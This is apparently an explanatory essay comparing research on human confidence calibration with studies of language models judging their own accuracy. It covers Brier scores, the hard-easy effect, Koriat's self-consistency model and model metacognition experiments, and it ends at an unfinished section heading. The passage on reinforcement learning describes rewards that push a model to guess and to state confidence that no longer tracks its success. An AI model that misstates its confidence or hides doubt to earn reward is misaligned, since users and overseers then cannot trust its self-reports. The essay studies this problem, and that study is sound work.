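# Human confidence, calibration training and what they teach about AI self-assessment

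## What it means to judge one's own performance well

Self-assessment is a person's or machine's judgment of its own work, such as whether an answer is right, a diagnosis is sound, or a repair is finished. Psychologists have measured the accuracy of these judgments since the mid-twentieth century, mostly by asking people to attach a probability to each answer and then counting how often they were right. People are generally overconfident, though researchers have argued for decades about how much, on which tasks, and why. Some professions judge themselves more accurately, most notably weather forecasters. Developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants) now train them to state the probability that their own answers are right, and the research on people is the longest precedent for this work.

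Suppose a coding agent, a language model that writes and edits software with little supervision, finishes a repair and reports that it is 90% sure the repair works. The outcome of this one repair cannot show whether the agent judged its work well. If the repair fails, it may be the one case in ten that the agent allowed for. If it works, an agent that says "90% sure" after every job would look just as good. Many reports are needed to check whether repairs marked 90% work nine times in ten and whether the agent gives lower figures to the ones that fail. The 90% must also refer to a particular standard for "works", because a test suite, a reviewer and a month of real use can produce different results for the same repair.

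Confidence is the stated probability that one's own answer, judgment or piece of work is correct. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and frequency of success, so that judgments made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Resolution, which psychologists also call discrimination or metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Overconfidence is the amount by which average confidence exceeds average accuracy. Keeping these definitions fixed is useful because researchers who study language models use such terms inconsistently. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a review of the field, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no agreed definition of metacognition and conflicting results on whether models can judge themselves at all.

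Confidence ratings can have perfect resolution and still be badly calibrated. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine someone who gives 100% to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. This person is enormously overconfident, and a user who took the 99% literally would be badly misled. But the resolution is perfect, because a user who knew the pattern could tell every right answer from every wrong one.

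### Scoring a run of probabilities

The usual way to score these judgments comes from weather forecasting. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed taking the stated probability, subtracting the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), squaring the difference and averaging over all the judgments. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

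Suppose the coding agent has done 100 tasks. It gave 50 of them a confidence of 90%, and 40 of those succeeded. It gave the other 50 a confidence of 60%, and 15 of those succeeded. Each success at 90% adds 0.01 to the total and each failure adds 0.81; at 60%, they add 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 23.5, so the Brier score, which is the average per task, is 0.235. The agent's average confidence was 75% and its success rate was 55%, so it was overconfident by 20 percentage points.

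A score of 0.235 on its own says little about what went wrong. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, reviews several ways of taking the Brier score apart, of which the one psychologists use most is due to Murphy:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each confidence level and the hit rate at that level, weighted by the share of judgments there. Despite its name, it measures miscalibration, so lower is better. In the example it is half of 0.1² plus half of 0.3², or 0.05. Resolution is the average squared gap between each level's hit rate and the overall hit rate, with the same weights. The two groups had hit rates of 80% and 30%, and the overall rate was 55%, so both gaps are 0.25 and resolution is 0.0625. Uncertainty is the overall hit rate times the overall miss rate, 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. Reliability minus resolution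 plus uncertainty is 0.05 − 0.0625 + 0.2475, which gives 0.235 again.

Anyone who has seen the agent's record can replace its 90% reports with 80% and its 60% reports with 30%. This improves the score to 0.185 without anybody learning anything new about any task. But no relabelling of the two groups can add resolution. An agent that says 55% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.2475, slightly worse than the overconfident agent, and its reports are useless for deciding which repairs to check. Yates shows that no other constant report would score better, because the best constant is the base rate, meaning how often attempts of this kind succeed. The example supports his complaint that research was dwelling on calibration, perhaps at the expense of more important qualities.

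Research on language models mostly uses two other measures. Expected calibration error is the average absolute gap between stated confidence and hit rate, weighted by the number of judgments at each confidence level. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly drawn success had higher confidence than a randomly drawn failure, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 means confidence does not separate successes from failures, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

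| What the agent says | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.05 | 0.0625 | 0.2475 | 0.235 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 80% and 30% | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.2475 | 0.185 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 55% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 | 0 | 0.50 |

The uncertainty term can make Brier scores misleading when two judges faced different cases. Yates describes two diagnosticians, A and B, of whom B was the better judge even though A had the lower, and so better, score (0.13 against 0.23). Only 10% of A's patients had the disease, against 45% of B's, so uncertainty alone accounts for 0.09 of A's score and 0.2475 of B's. Subtracting it leaves 0.04 for A and −0.0175 for B. A would have scored better by saying 10% for every patient. It is easy to make the same mistake by comparing the raw scores of two models on different benchmarks.

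Yates attributes the uncertainty term to "nature", since a forecaster can't affect whether it rains. Self-assessment differs from weather forecasting because an agent that predicts whether its repairs will succeed also makes those repairs, so it partly determines its own success rate.

AUROC has a related weakness. People who are better at a task have more information about each case, which also helps them tell their right answers from their wrong ones. A higher AUROC may therefore reflect only greater skill at the task. Meta-d' corrects for this. In signal detection theory, the standard account of how an observer tells two kinds of noisy signal apart, d' measures how well the observer separates them. Meta-d' is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the actual confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d' by d' gives the M-ratio, which is 1 when the ratings use all the information that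 went into the answers and less than 1 when they use only part of it.

Servajean and Servajean computed the M-ratio for three models from 2025: GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. Each model made at least 10,000 judgments on each of three tasks: whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Every M-ratio was between 0.5 and 1. GPT-5 was much better at detecting the missing word, with a d' more than double that of either other model. But its lead in M-ratio was too uncertain to count as a practical difference, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 was any better at judging when its answers were right.

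Meta-d' requires a task with two possible answers, so it doesn't suit software repair. Servajean and Servajean also note that recent work has questioned whether the M-ratio is independent of skill. For open-ended work, an evaluator is mostly left with AUROC and would be wise to compare agents on tasks where they succeed about equally often.

### What people do in the laboratory

The classic experiment is a quiz. The participant reads a question with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, picks one, and states the probability that it is right, from 50% (a pure guess) to 100% (certainty). When Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked participants questions like this in 1977, confidence was systematically higher than accuracy.

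*Calibration of probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982) is a widely cited survey of the early research. According to the summary of its 1981 version, reprinted in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), people are overconfident in most tasks, and more so in harder ones. They also act as though they can distinguish degrees of uncertainty much more finely than they can. When they estimate a quantity by giving a range that should miss the true value only 2% of the time, it misses 20 to 50% of the time.

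"Overconfidence" in this literature covers at least three different errors, which *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when a student believes she got five questions right but got three. Overplacement is wrongly thinking you did better than others. Overprecision is being too sure of a belief, and the standard example is giving too narrow a range for an unknown quantity. A student can be overprecise while underestimating herself, for example if she is 90% sure that she failed but is wrong about such things far more than 10% of the time.

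The absinthe experiment cannot separate overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure that one answer is right is both errors at once. By Moore and Healy's count, about three quarters of studies of overestimation use this design. An agent's statement that it is 90% sure a repair works has the same ambiguity. To separate the two errors, one would ask the agent to estimate how many of a batch of 100 repairs work and to give a range for that estimate.

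People are overconfident on question sets where they get fewer than about 75% right and underconfident on easier sets, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. In *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, Baranski and Petrusic (1994) found the effect outside trivia too, when people compared things they could see. They also found that resolution dropped as the comparisons got harder. Signal detection theory predicts this drop, since a hard comparison provides less information on which to base a confidence rating. The drop makes stated confidence less useful on difficult work, where people may most want to rely on it.

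### How much of the hard-easy effect is an artefact

From the early 1990s, a number of researchers argued that the experiments themselves had produced much of this overconfidence. One criticism concerned the choice of questions. *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) uses the example of a person who is asked which of two German cities is larger and, not knowing, relies on a clue. In West Germany in 1988/89, when only one of two cities had a football team in the top division, that city was the larger in 91% of pairs. A person who has learned this from experience will say she is about 90% confident, and over pairs drawn at random she will be well calibrated. But quiz writers favour questions with surprising answers. If the clue works for only 70% of the pairs they choose, she will be some 20 points overconfident, even though her knowledge is the same.

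Those who believed the overconfidence bias was real replied that randomly sampled questions are easier, so the absence of overconfidence was another instance of the hard-easy effect. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, then challenged the hard-easy effect itself, with mostly arithmetical arguments.

The confidence scale runs from 50%, for a guess, to 100%, for certainty. People who are a little careless in turning a feeling into a number can therefore only err upward when they are guessing and downward when they feel certain. These random errors raise confidence on hard sets of questions and lower it on easy ones, so the crossover from overconfidence to underconfidence should fall near the middle of the scale, at 75%, which is where experimenters found it.

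The way researchers compute overconfidence can also create an apparent hard-easy effect. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so any error in measuring accuracy enters the score with its sign reversed. Juslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example of four groups, all of them truly 75% confident and 75% accurate. By the luck of the questions, two groups score 80% and two score 70%. The correlation between overconfidence and accuracy is then −1, even though the underlying figures contain no hard-easy effect.

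The remaining argument is regression to the mean, and its best-known version is by Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994). Confidence and accuracy go together only loosely. Pick out the answers to which people gave 95%, and the pick will contain a surplus of cases where noise had pushed the number up, so their accuracy will fall short of 95% even if the underlying judgment has no slant. (Critics raise the same point against the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that the least skilled overrate themselves most.)

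Juslin and colleagues reviewed studies that used two-answer general-knowledge questions. The hard-easy effect nearly vanished when they controlled for the scale ends and the shared error, and they found very little support for a bias in how people process what they know. They also found that random and hand-picked question sets gave different results, as Gigerenzer and colleagues had predicted, and that difficulty could not explain the difference.

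This is a strong argument against the theory that people search their memories for flattering evidence, but a weaker one against the practical worry about overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues accept that some regression is genuine, in that certain people and certain subjects combine low accuracy with too much confidence and will do so again on a retest. For someone relying on "90% sure" judgments that are right 70% of the time, it matters little whether the cause is self-flattery or noise. The objection does matter for testing models. An evaluator who sorts tasks into hard and easy by the model's own success rate, and then computes overconfidence from the same attempts, will find some hard-easy effect in almost any model. Using one set of attempts to measure difficulty and a fresh set to measure overconfidence avoids this problem.

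Moore and Healy's own experiment shows what is left when one leaves the two-answer format behind. They gave 82 students 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each, a third of them easy, a third medium and a third hard. Students did not rate single answers. Before and after each quiz they spread 100% over the eleven possible scores, and did the same for the score of a randomly chosen earlier participant. They earned money for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, a formula that pays best, on average, for reporting what one really believes. These are the averages after the quiz:

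| Quizzes | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 | −1.36 |

So the hard-easy effect is there, and overplacement runs the opposite way: after hard quizzes students thought they had done better than they had, and also thought they had done worse than other people. Moore and Healy explain both without any appeal to vanity. Before a quiz the students expected to score 5.36. Afterwards each had a rough sense of how it had gone, and a sensible person who knows that her sense is rough settles somewhere between it and what she expected beforehand:

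estimate = w × prior expectation + (1 − w) × impression of the quiz

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the impression gets less trustworthy. On the table's averages, estimates moved about 17% of the way towards 5.36 on the hard quizzes and about 6% on the easy ones, which fits with people knowing less about how they did when the questions are hard. (Some of the 17% may arise because a score of 0.71 out of 10 leaves hardly any room to guess too low.) The students knew even less about how others did, so their guesses about others moved further, which is enough to produce the overplacement column.

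Overprecision persisted, with students giving ranges that were too narrow at every level of difficulty. Ranges to which they assigned a 90.5% probability contained the true score 73.1% of the time. The hit rate was 55.1% before the quiz and 85.6% for their own and others' scores after they took it. Moore and Healy say that their theory does not explain overprecision. It appears to be the most persistent of the three errors, and average scores alone would not reveal it. On the medium quizzes, the students' estimates were almost exactly right on average, but their ranges were still too narrow.

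The researchers noticed a loophole in the payment scheme. A student could predict a score of zero, miss every question on purpose, and collect the full reward for self-prediction. Students had little incentive to do this, because that reward was $4 and a good quiz score could earn up to $25. They scored 0 or 1 on only 11 of the 492 easy quizzes, and only three of those scores followed a prediction below 2.

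### What reinforcement learning pays for

What gets rewarded also matters a great deal for language models. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task many times, and a grader, which may be a set of tests, an answer key, a person or another model, scores each attempt. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely and outputs like the low-scoring ones less likely. If a grader gives 1 to a code repair that passes the tests and 0 to one that fails, two attempts with identical code get the same reward even when one is marked "90% sure" and the other "30% sure". The reward therefore does nothing to make the stated confidence more accurate. It also discourages the model from declining a task when in doubt, because a guess with a 10% chance of passing scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. A model trained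 this way may still state sensible probabilities because of habits from earlier training.

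## What a feeling of confidence is based on

To put a probability on an answer, a person needs some sign of whether it is right. In 1965 the psychologist Joseph Hart proposed an internal monitor that detects whether a fact is stored in memory, even when the person cannot yet recall it. Other theories treated confidence as a direct reading of how strong a memory is. Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, reports that most researchers in the field now think people instead infer how likely they are to be right from cues, such as how quickly an answer came to mind. Cues can mislead, so a cue-based theory has to explain why confidence is usually informative as well as why it sometimes fails.

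People are more confident in answers that come quickly. This is sensible, because right answers usually come faster than wrong ones. But experimenters can make an answer come faster without making it more likely to be right. When Kelley and Lindsay (1993) showed participants possible answers before a quiz, the participants recalled those answers faster and were more confident in them. In an experiment by Koriat and colleagues, people who had to list four reasons for an answer ended up less confident than people who had to list only one. The difficulty of finding four reasons seems to have lowered their confidence more than the extra reasons raised it.

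People also fail to use relevant things they know when judging how confident to be. Students who studied a list of word pairs predicted about the same level of recall whether they expected the test immediately, a week later or a year later. They surely knew that people forget things over a year, but this didn't affect their predictions.

Confidence also depends on the evidence for an answer. Griffin and Tversky (1992) distinguished the strength of evidence, meaning how lopsided it is, from its weight, meaning how much of it there is. If a coin favours one side 60% of the time and you don't know which, three heads in three spins and ten heads in 17 spins are equally good evidence that it favours heads. Heads lead by three in both cases, so the probability is 77%. But three out of three feels more convincing. Griffin and Tversky argued that people attend mostly to strength and adjust too little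 for weight, which makes them overconfident when the evidence is striking but limited and underconfident when it is plentiful but mixed.

More evidence can also raise confidence much more than it raises accuracy. Oskamp (1965) gave 32 judges, eight of them clinical psychologists, the history of one real patient in four instalments. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 five-option questions and said how confident they were. Between the first instalment and the last, average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, while accuracy rose from 26% to 28%. Guessing would have given 20%. The evidence may have seemed to grow stronger as well as longer, because a reader can fit new details of a life story to an opinion already formed. That could explain why the extra pages raised confidence, even though the coin example might suggest that people would ignore them. With only one patient, the experiment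 cannot show how often extra material helps this little.

### Koriat's self-consistency model

The most developed cue-based account of confidence in two-answer questions began with a puzzling result. In 1975 Koriat gave people pairs of opposites from languages they did not speak, such as *chou* and *mei*, and asked which word meant "beautiful" and which "ugly". They got 58.1% right, a little better than chance, presumably because some sounds suggest some meanings. They also had some idea of when they were right, getting 54% correct when they called their answer a wild guess and 66% when they called it reasonably likely to be right. They could hardly have been checking their answers against memory, because they did not know the languages.

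A year later Koriat repeated the experiment with many pairs that most people get wrong. On those pairs, people were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. In both studies, people were more confident when they chose the popular answer, which in the first study was usually correct.

The self-consistency model explains how someone can follow the popular choice without knowing what anyone else chose. It works in four steps:

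1. A question with two possible answers calls up considerations: facts, associations, images and hunches. Each favours one answer. People with similar experience draw on much the same pool.
2. On any one occasion a person draws only a few considerations from the pool. Koriat assumes about seven. (People asked to list their reasons gave 3.17 on average, but many hunches are hard to put into words.)
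3. Each consideration counts as one vote, and the person picks the answer with more votes.
4. Confidence follows how far the votes agree. The person does not go back over the reasons, but has a sense of how much conflict, effort and time the choice involved, and this reflects the agreement.

Suppose 70% of the considerations in the pool favour answer A. A person who draws seven and goes with the majority will choose A 87% of the time. People who choose A will have an average of 5.2 considerations supporting their choice, compared with 4.3 for people who choose B, and will therefore feel surer. These figures are the same whichever answer is correct, so if the answer is B, most people will be wrong, and they will feel surer on average than the people who are right.

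In this model, confidence is an estimate of whether a person would give the same answer again. Koriat compares the person to a scientist who takes a repeatable result for a true one. Overconfidence appears when researchers score that estimate against the truth, because repeatable answers can be wrong.

Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, tested the idea by asking 41 students 105 two-choice general-knowledge questions, many of them chosen to be deceptive. The students rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. Koriat sorted the questions by whether at least 28 of the 41 students agreed on an answer, then measured resolution with gamma, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when confidence is unrelated to correctness.

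| Type of question | Number | Gamma between confidence and correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Most students chose the right answer | 35 | 0.47 |
| No clear majority | 57 | 0.04 |
| Most students chose the wrong answer | 13 | −0.24 |

On the 13 deceptive questions, higher confidence was a sign that the student was wrong. The link between speed and accuracy was also reversed, with wrong answers coming faster than right ones. The pattern held for both the less and the more knowledgeable half of the students.

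On the same 13 questions, average confidence was 69.2% and accuracy was 22.9%. The scale forces much of that gap because students could not report confidence below 50%. Even a student who called every answer a guess would have been overconfident by 27 points. The negative gamma is better evidence, because the scale does not force confidence to be higher on wrong answers than on right ones.

The students answered all the questions a second time, which let Koriat check the claim about repetition. They repeated 95% of the answers in which their confidence had been above their own median, and 74% of the others.

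An answer's popularity does not fully explain people's confidence in it. Koriat compared the deceptive questions with ordinary ones on which students had agreed equally often. Students were 15.8 points more confident in the popular answer than in the unpopular one when the popular answer was right, but only 4.8 points more confident when it was wrong. The model predicts the same difference in both cases. Perhaps a few students knew the answers to the deceptive questions and were rightly sure of them. Still, *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) reports the basic reversal consistently across 16 experiments in several fields.

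Gigerenzer and colleagues had already blamed quiz writers in overconfidence research for choosing too many deceptive questions. Koriat found that such questions damage resolution as well as calibration. On a test of ordinary questions, people will look good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, largely because most of their answers are right.

Koriat also holds that confidence depends partly on a second cue, accessibility, which is how much a question brings to mind, regardless of which answer that material supports. This would explain why Oskamp's judges, who had more to think about after each instalment, grew more confident without becoming more accurate.

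### What models learn when trained to predict their accuracy

Researchers can study the same cue more directly in a language model. The model assigns a probability to every option in a multiple-choice question, so they can calculate how concentrated its answer is without asking the question repeatedly. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) used these probabilities in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* to study what a model learns when developers train it to judge its own accuracy.

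They took ten fairly small open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download, and trained each to predict its accuracy on a question before answering it. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic. Whole topics went either into training or into the test, so a model might train on some branches of medicine and face ophthalmology only in the test. Accuracy here means the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Output consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities are:

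consistency = 1 − (entropy of the probabilities) / log(number of options)

Entropy measures spread. Consistency is 0 when a model gives every option the same probability and 1 when it puts everything on one option. A model that gives 97% to one wrong option out of four, and 1% to each of the others, has a consistency of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.01. A predictor that relied on consistency alone would be badly wrong about this question, as Koriat's students were about the deceptive questions.

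Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy on the test topics, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73. Some of this increase may not come from learning, because the two figures were measured differently. Before training, the models stated their confidence as a number. Afterwards, Yax and colleagues read the prediction from a probe, a simple formula that turns a model's internal activity into a number. That activity may have held useful information that the untrained models did not put into words. The training also left each network unable to answer the questions, so the trained version was in effect a separate tool for predicting what the original would do.

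On test questions in science and medicine, the predictions matched consistency better than accuracy. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation on medical questions was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It gave high predictions to many questions on which it reliably chose a wrong option. It also never predicted less than 25%, the score expected from guessing, even on the many questions where its accuracy was close to zero.

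On arithmetic, the same model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the training data. The arithmetic test problems closely resembled the training problems, whereas philosophy and ophthalmology were separate from the training topics. In support of this explanation, the predictions of models trained on arithmetic went back to tracking consistency on science and medicine questions. Across 38,581 test questions, predictions also followed consistency more closely the further a question lay from the training data. Predictions began to track consistency early in training. They began to track accuracy later, and only on questions close to the training data.

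Yax and colleagues describe the two signals as first-person and third-person. The first-person signal is consistency, a property of the model's own state that is available for any question. The third-person signal is knowledge of the model's record, such as that it does well at two-digit sums and badly at long division, which anyone who has seen the record could also know. Neither signal lets the model notice an error that it makes every time. A model may have learned a false belief from its training text as firmly as a true one, and its internal state may not differ between the two.

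The parallel with Koriat is close but not exact. Koriat used students' repeated answers and other people's choices to estimate the agreement among several considerations, while Yax and colleagues measured the spread of probabilities in a single output. They also tested models only on multiple-choice questions, answered without written reasoning, so it is uncertain how far the results carry over to larger models or to work such as repairing software.

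### Is a model's confidence about itself?

In Koriat's account, people have similar confidence in an answer because they draw on a shared pool of considerations. Language models train on much of the same text, so they might share one too. In that case, a model's claim that it can answer a question may only reflect how easy the question looks, rather than the model's own ability. This difference matters to anyone who wants to give each task to whichever of several models is most likely to succeed.

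In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models yes-or-no questions about whether they could solve particular problems from six benchmarks, which covered general facts, academic subjects, law, mathematics and scientific programming. By "individuated metacognition" they mean a model's ability, beyond what it shares with other models, to judge its own chances on a question without trying to answer it.

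On factual questions, most of the variation in the models' answers came from one shared scale of difficulty. The models largely agreed on which questions were harder, but differed in where on the scale they switched from yes to no. When two models disagreed about a question, the one that answered yes was nearly always the generally more confident one.

They then tested, for every pair of models, whether the model that was more confident about a question was also more likely to get it right. They measured this with Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, which is 0 when there is no relation. It averaged 0.037 on general facts, 0.025 on olympiad mathematics and 0.072 on a second set of mathematics problems. Even these small values may not reflect self-knowledge. Suppose one model in a pair refuses every question and always says that it cannot answer. The other model is more confident whenever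 it says it can answer, and does better whenever it is right. The pair's correlation will therefore be positive as long as the other model can tell easy questions from hard ones, which it can do without knowing its own particular abilities. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar overall accuracy, the relation disappeared everywhere except on the second mathematics set.

The exception arose because models with special training in reasoning often started solving the problem when asked whether they could solve it, and based their answer on how the attempt went. The relation was significant only between a model with this training and one without it. Moran and Whiting don't count solving the problem first as self-knowledge, because the model is using the ability it was supposed to judge. A user may not care how the model reaches its assessment, but working out the answer takes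 more computation than quickly guessing whether the model can solve the problem.

The models' pooled answers also predicted a model's successes better than its own answers did. For Claude 3 Haiku on general facts, the average yes-or-no answer across all the models had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for Haiku's own answer averaged over 20 attempts. Averaging over many models cancels noise, so this result alone would not show that a model lacks private knowledge of itself. Together with the comparison of pairs, it suggests that any such knowledge contributes little to models' answers.

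A yes in this study could mean 55% confidence or 95%, and the main analysis used only one answer from each model. The statistical method assumes that a smooth, bell-shaped scale lies behind the yes-or-no answers, and this assumption failed on mathematics and programming. Moran and Whiting also removed background passages from some of the questions, which may have made several ambiguous.

A model's yes or no may also leave out information that the model has. On three of the six benchmarks, a crude formula that counted features such as hedging words in a model's reasoning about its chances predicted success better than the model's own answer. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to rate several things, including effort, ability and confidence, after each of a wide range of tasks. Ratings of effort or ability likewise usually predicted failure better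 than ratings of confidence. Using the best rating for each model in place of confidence raised AUROC by 7 to 10 percentage points on average. This comparison slightly favours the alternatives, since there were six of them to choose from, but the result fits the human research, in which effort is one of the cues people base their confidence on.

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder and colleagues, 2025). They trained models to predict their own behaviour in imagined situations, such as whether they would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model on a record of the first one's behaviour to make the same predictions. The first model was better at predicting itself, which suggests that it used information about itself that the record did not contain. Self-prediction worked on simple tasks but failed on more complex ones.

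These findings can all be true because the studies tested different abilities. Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can predict what it will do, while Moran and Whiting tested whether it can predict where it will be right and another model wrong. A model could correctly predict that it will answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia and still fail to predict that the answer is wrong. Training also matters, since Binder and colleagues trained their models for the task and Moran and Whiting did not. The consistency signal in Yax and colleagues' models looks like this limited kind of privileged access, but their main analyses compared signals within a model and did not test whether an outside model could predict the same thing.

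The safest interpretation is that training can make a cue more accurate without giving a model access to whether it is right. A coding agent trained on its own record may learn that it succeeds at nine in ten repairs of a familiar kind, which makes its "90% sure" useful for those repairs. On unfamiliar software, the same 90% may mainly mean that the agent would write the same repair again. If it misunderstands how the software works, it could confidently write the same faulty repair every time. An evaluator will rarely see this on ordinary tasks, just as Koriat's first study of foreign words did not show what people were relying on. Detecting it requires tasks that the agent fails in the same way on every attempt.

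## Confidence before, during and after an attempt

A coding agent can estimate its chance of success before, during or after a repair. Psychologists call an estimate made beforehand prospective confidence and one made afterwards retrospective confidence. A prospective estimate helps a manager decide whether to give the agent the job, and a retrospective one helps a reviewer decide how closely to check the result.

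People's confidence in their performance is usually more accurate after they attempt a task than before, as expected, since they have also seen how the attempt went. Experiments with language models have given mixed results, and some suggest that models judge their chances better before there is any finished work to look at.

### What people learn from an attempt

People keep thinking about a question after they answer it, which is why someone can press the wrong key and know it at once. Pleskac and Busemeyer (2010) built this into a model of confidence. Evidence for each option accumulates until it reaches a threshold, and the person chooses. Evidence keeps accumulating after the choice, and the person's confidence depends on how much there is for each option when they give the rating. Someone who chose "left" on weak evidence may have better evidence for "right" a second later, and will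 then report low confidence.

Fleming and Daw (2017) added that the answer itself is a clue to whether it is correct. In their model, the process that judges an answer has its own noisy information about the question, which only partly overlaps with the information that produced the answer. If the judging process has information favouring "left" and the person has just answered "right", the answer is more likely to be wrong. People who rate their confidence before answering don't yet have this clue.

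Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń (2016), in *But I Was So Sure!*, tested whether confidence ratings are more accurate when people answer first. They gave 97 volunteers 30 scrambled Polish words, with 20 seconds to work on each. A suggested solution then appeared for about a third of a second, and the volunteers said whether it was correct. Half of the suggestions were wrong, but differed from the true solution by only a letter or two. One group rated their confidence after answering, another after seeing the suggestion but before answering, and a third before seeing the suggestion. The scale had four steps, from "I am guessing" to "I am very confident".

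The main analysis covered 86 participants, leaving out those who did little better than chance. Their fitted model implies these accuracy rates for a typical participant:

| When participants rated their confidence | Accuracy when "guessing" | Accuracy when "very confident" |
|---|---|---|
| After answering | 53% | 88% |
| After seeing the suggestion, before answering | 65% | 86% |
| Before seeing the suggestion | 65% | 82% |

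Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best when people had already answered. The comparison between the top two rows is more interesting because both groups had seen the suggestion and differed only in whether they had answered. It is also the weaker result, since it just reached significance (p = 0.046) on a one-tailed test in the predicted direction.

Fleming, Massoni and colleagues (2016), in *Metacognition about the past and future*, found a bigger gap between confidence before and after a choice. Their 39 participants decided 200 times which of two circles contained more dots, and were right about 67% of the time. They rated their confidence after every choice, and before every fifth choice they also predicted whether they would get it right. The ratings made afterward were clearly better at distinguishing right choices from wrong ones than the predictions, which did no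 better than chance (AUROC indistinguishable from 0.5).

But the participants had very little to base a prediction on. They made it before seeing the dots, and the experimenters had kept the difficulty constant, so the best strategy was to predict about 67% every time, which would have given an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Instead, participants based their predictions largely on how confident they had felt over the previous few trials.

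Making the choice helped participants tell which of their answers were wrong, but it did not correct their general overconfidence. They were overconfident both before and after choosing, with no significant difference between the two, and those who were more overconfident in their predictions tended to be more overconfident afterwards (a correlation of 0.43).

Confidence can follow a different pattern when people judge a whole test. In *The Role of Answer Justification in Multiple-Choice Testing*, students who took an ordinary multiple-choice test overestimated their scores beforehand, but afterwards their estimates were more accurate or even too low. Researchers call this improvement in accuracy the postdiction superiority effect.

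### Defending a choice

Committing to an answer can also distort a person's judgment of it. Knox and Inkster (1968) asked people at a racetrack how likely their horse was to win. Those who had just placed a bet were more confident than those who were about to place one, although nothing had happened in between to improve the horse's chances. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of doubting a choice one can no longer undo.

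An attempt provides new evidence but may also provide a reason to ignore it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what is at stake. A doctor who has announced a diagnosis may find it harder to reconsider than someone who has answered an anagram, because the doctor has more invested in the answer. But having to defend an answer does not always inflate confidence. In the multiple-choice study, students who had to justify their answers tended to underestimate their scores. This result needs caution because the measure of bias combines students' actual performance with their estimates of it.

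### People and chatbots at the same games

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people and chatbots on a game of recognising quick sketches, a general trivia game and a trivia game about an unnamed university. After a short practice round, both people and chatbots predicted how many items they would get right. After the game, they estimated how many they had got right. Each cell below gives the average number correct, the prediction and the later estimate, in that order.

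| | Sketches (20 items) | General trivia (22 items) | University trivia (30 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 / 13.1 / 12.9 | 11.5 / 11.2 / 9.7 | 15.5 / 18.0 / 16.7 |
| ChatGPT | 12.5 / 13.2 / 16.1 | 13.8 / 17.1 / 17.2 | 16.3 / 22.7 / 22.9 |
| Gemini | 0.9 / 10.0 / 14.4 | 9.8 / 14.8 / 16.5 | 16.7 / 17.8 / 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | 16.2 / 14.1 / 15.1 | 19.3 / 18.9 / 20.3 |
| Claude Haiku | not tested | 13.2 / 14.8 / 13.7 | 14.1 / 18.0 / 17.5 |

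Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch in 20 on average, but afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14. Its estimate had moved further from its true score, unlike those of Moore and Healy's students after a hard quiz.

People's estimates improved after the sketches, improved marginally after the university trivia and did not change significantly after the general trivia, as measured by the average size of the error. The chatbots' estimates got worse in six of their ten comparisons in the table, improved in three and stayed about the same in one. All three improvements came from Claude models, so at least some chatbots can learn from an attempt.

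The chatbots mostly went wrong in estimating how many sketches they had guessed correctly overall. On single sketches, ChatGPT's confidence separated right guesses from wrong ones about as well as people's did, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.79, but it still overestimated its total. These were free chatbots from 2024 and early 2025, and short games are very different from software repair.

### When a second copy judges a coding agent's work

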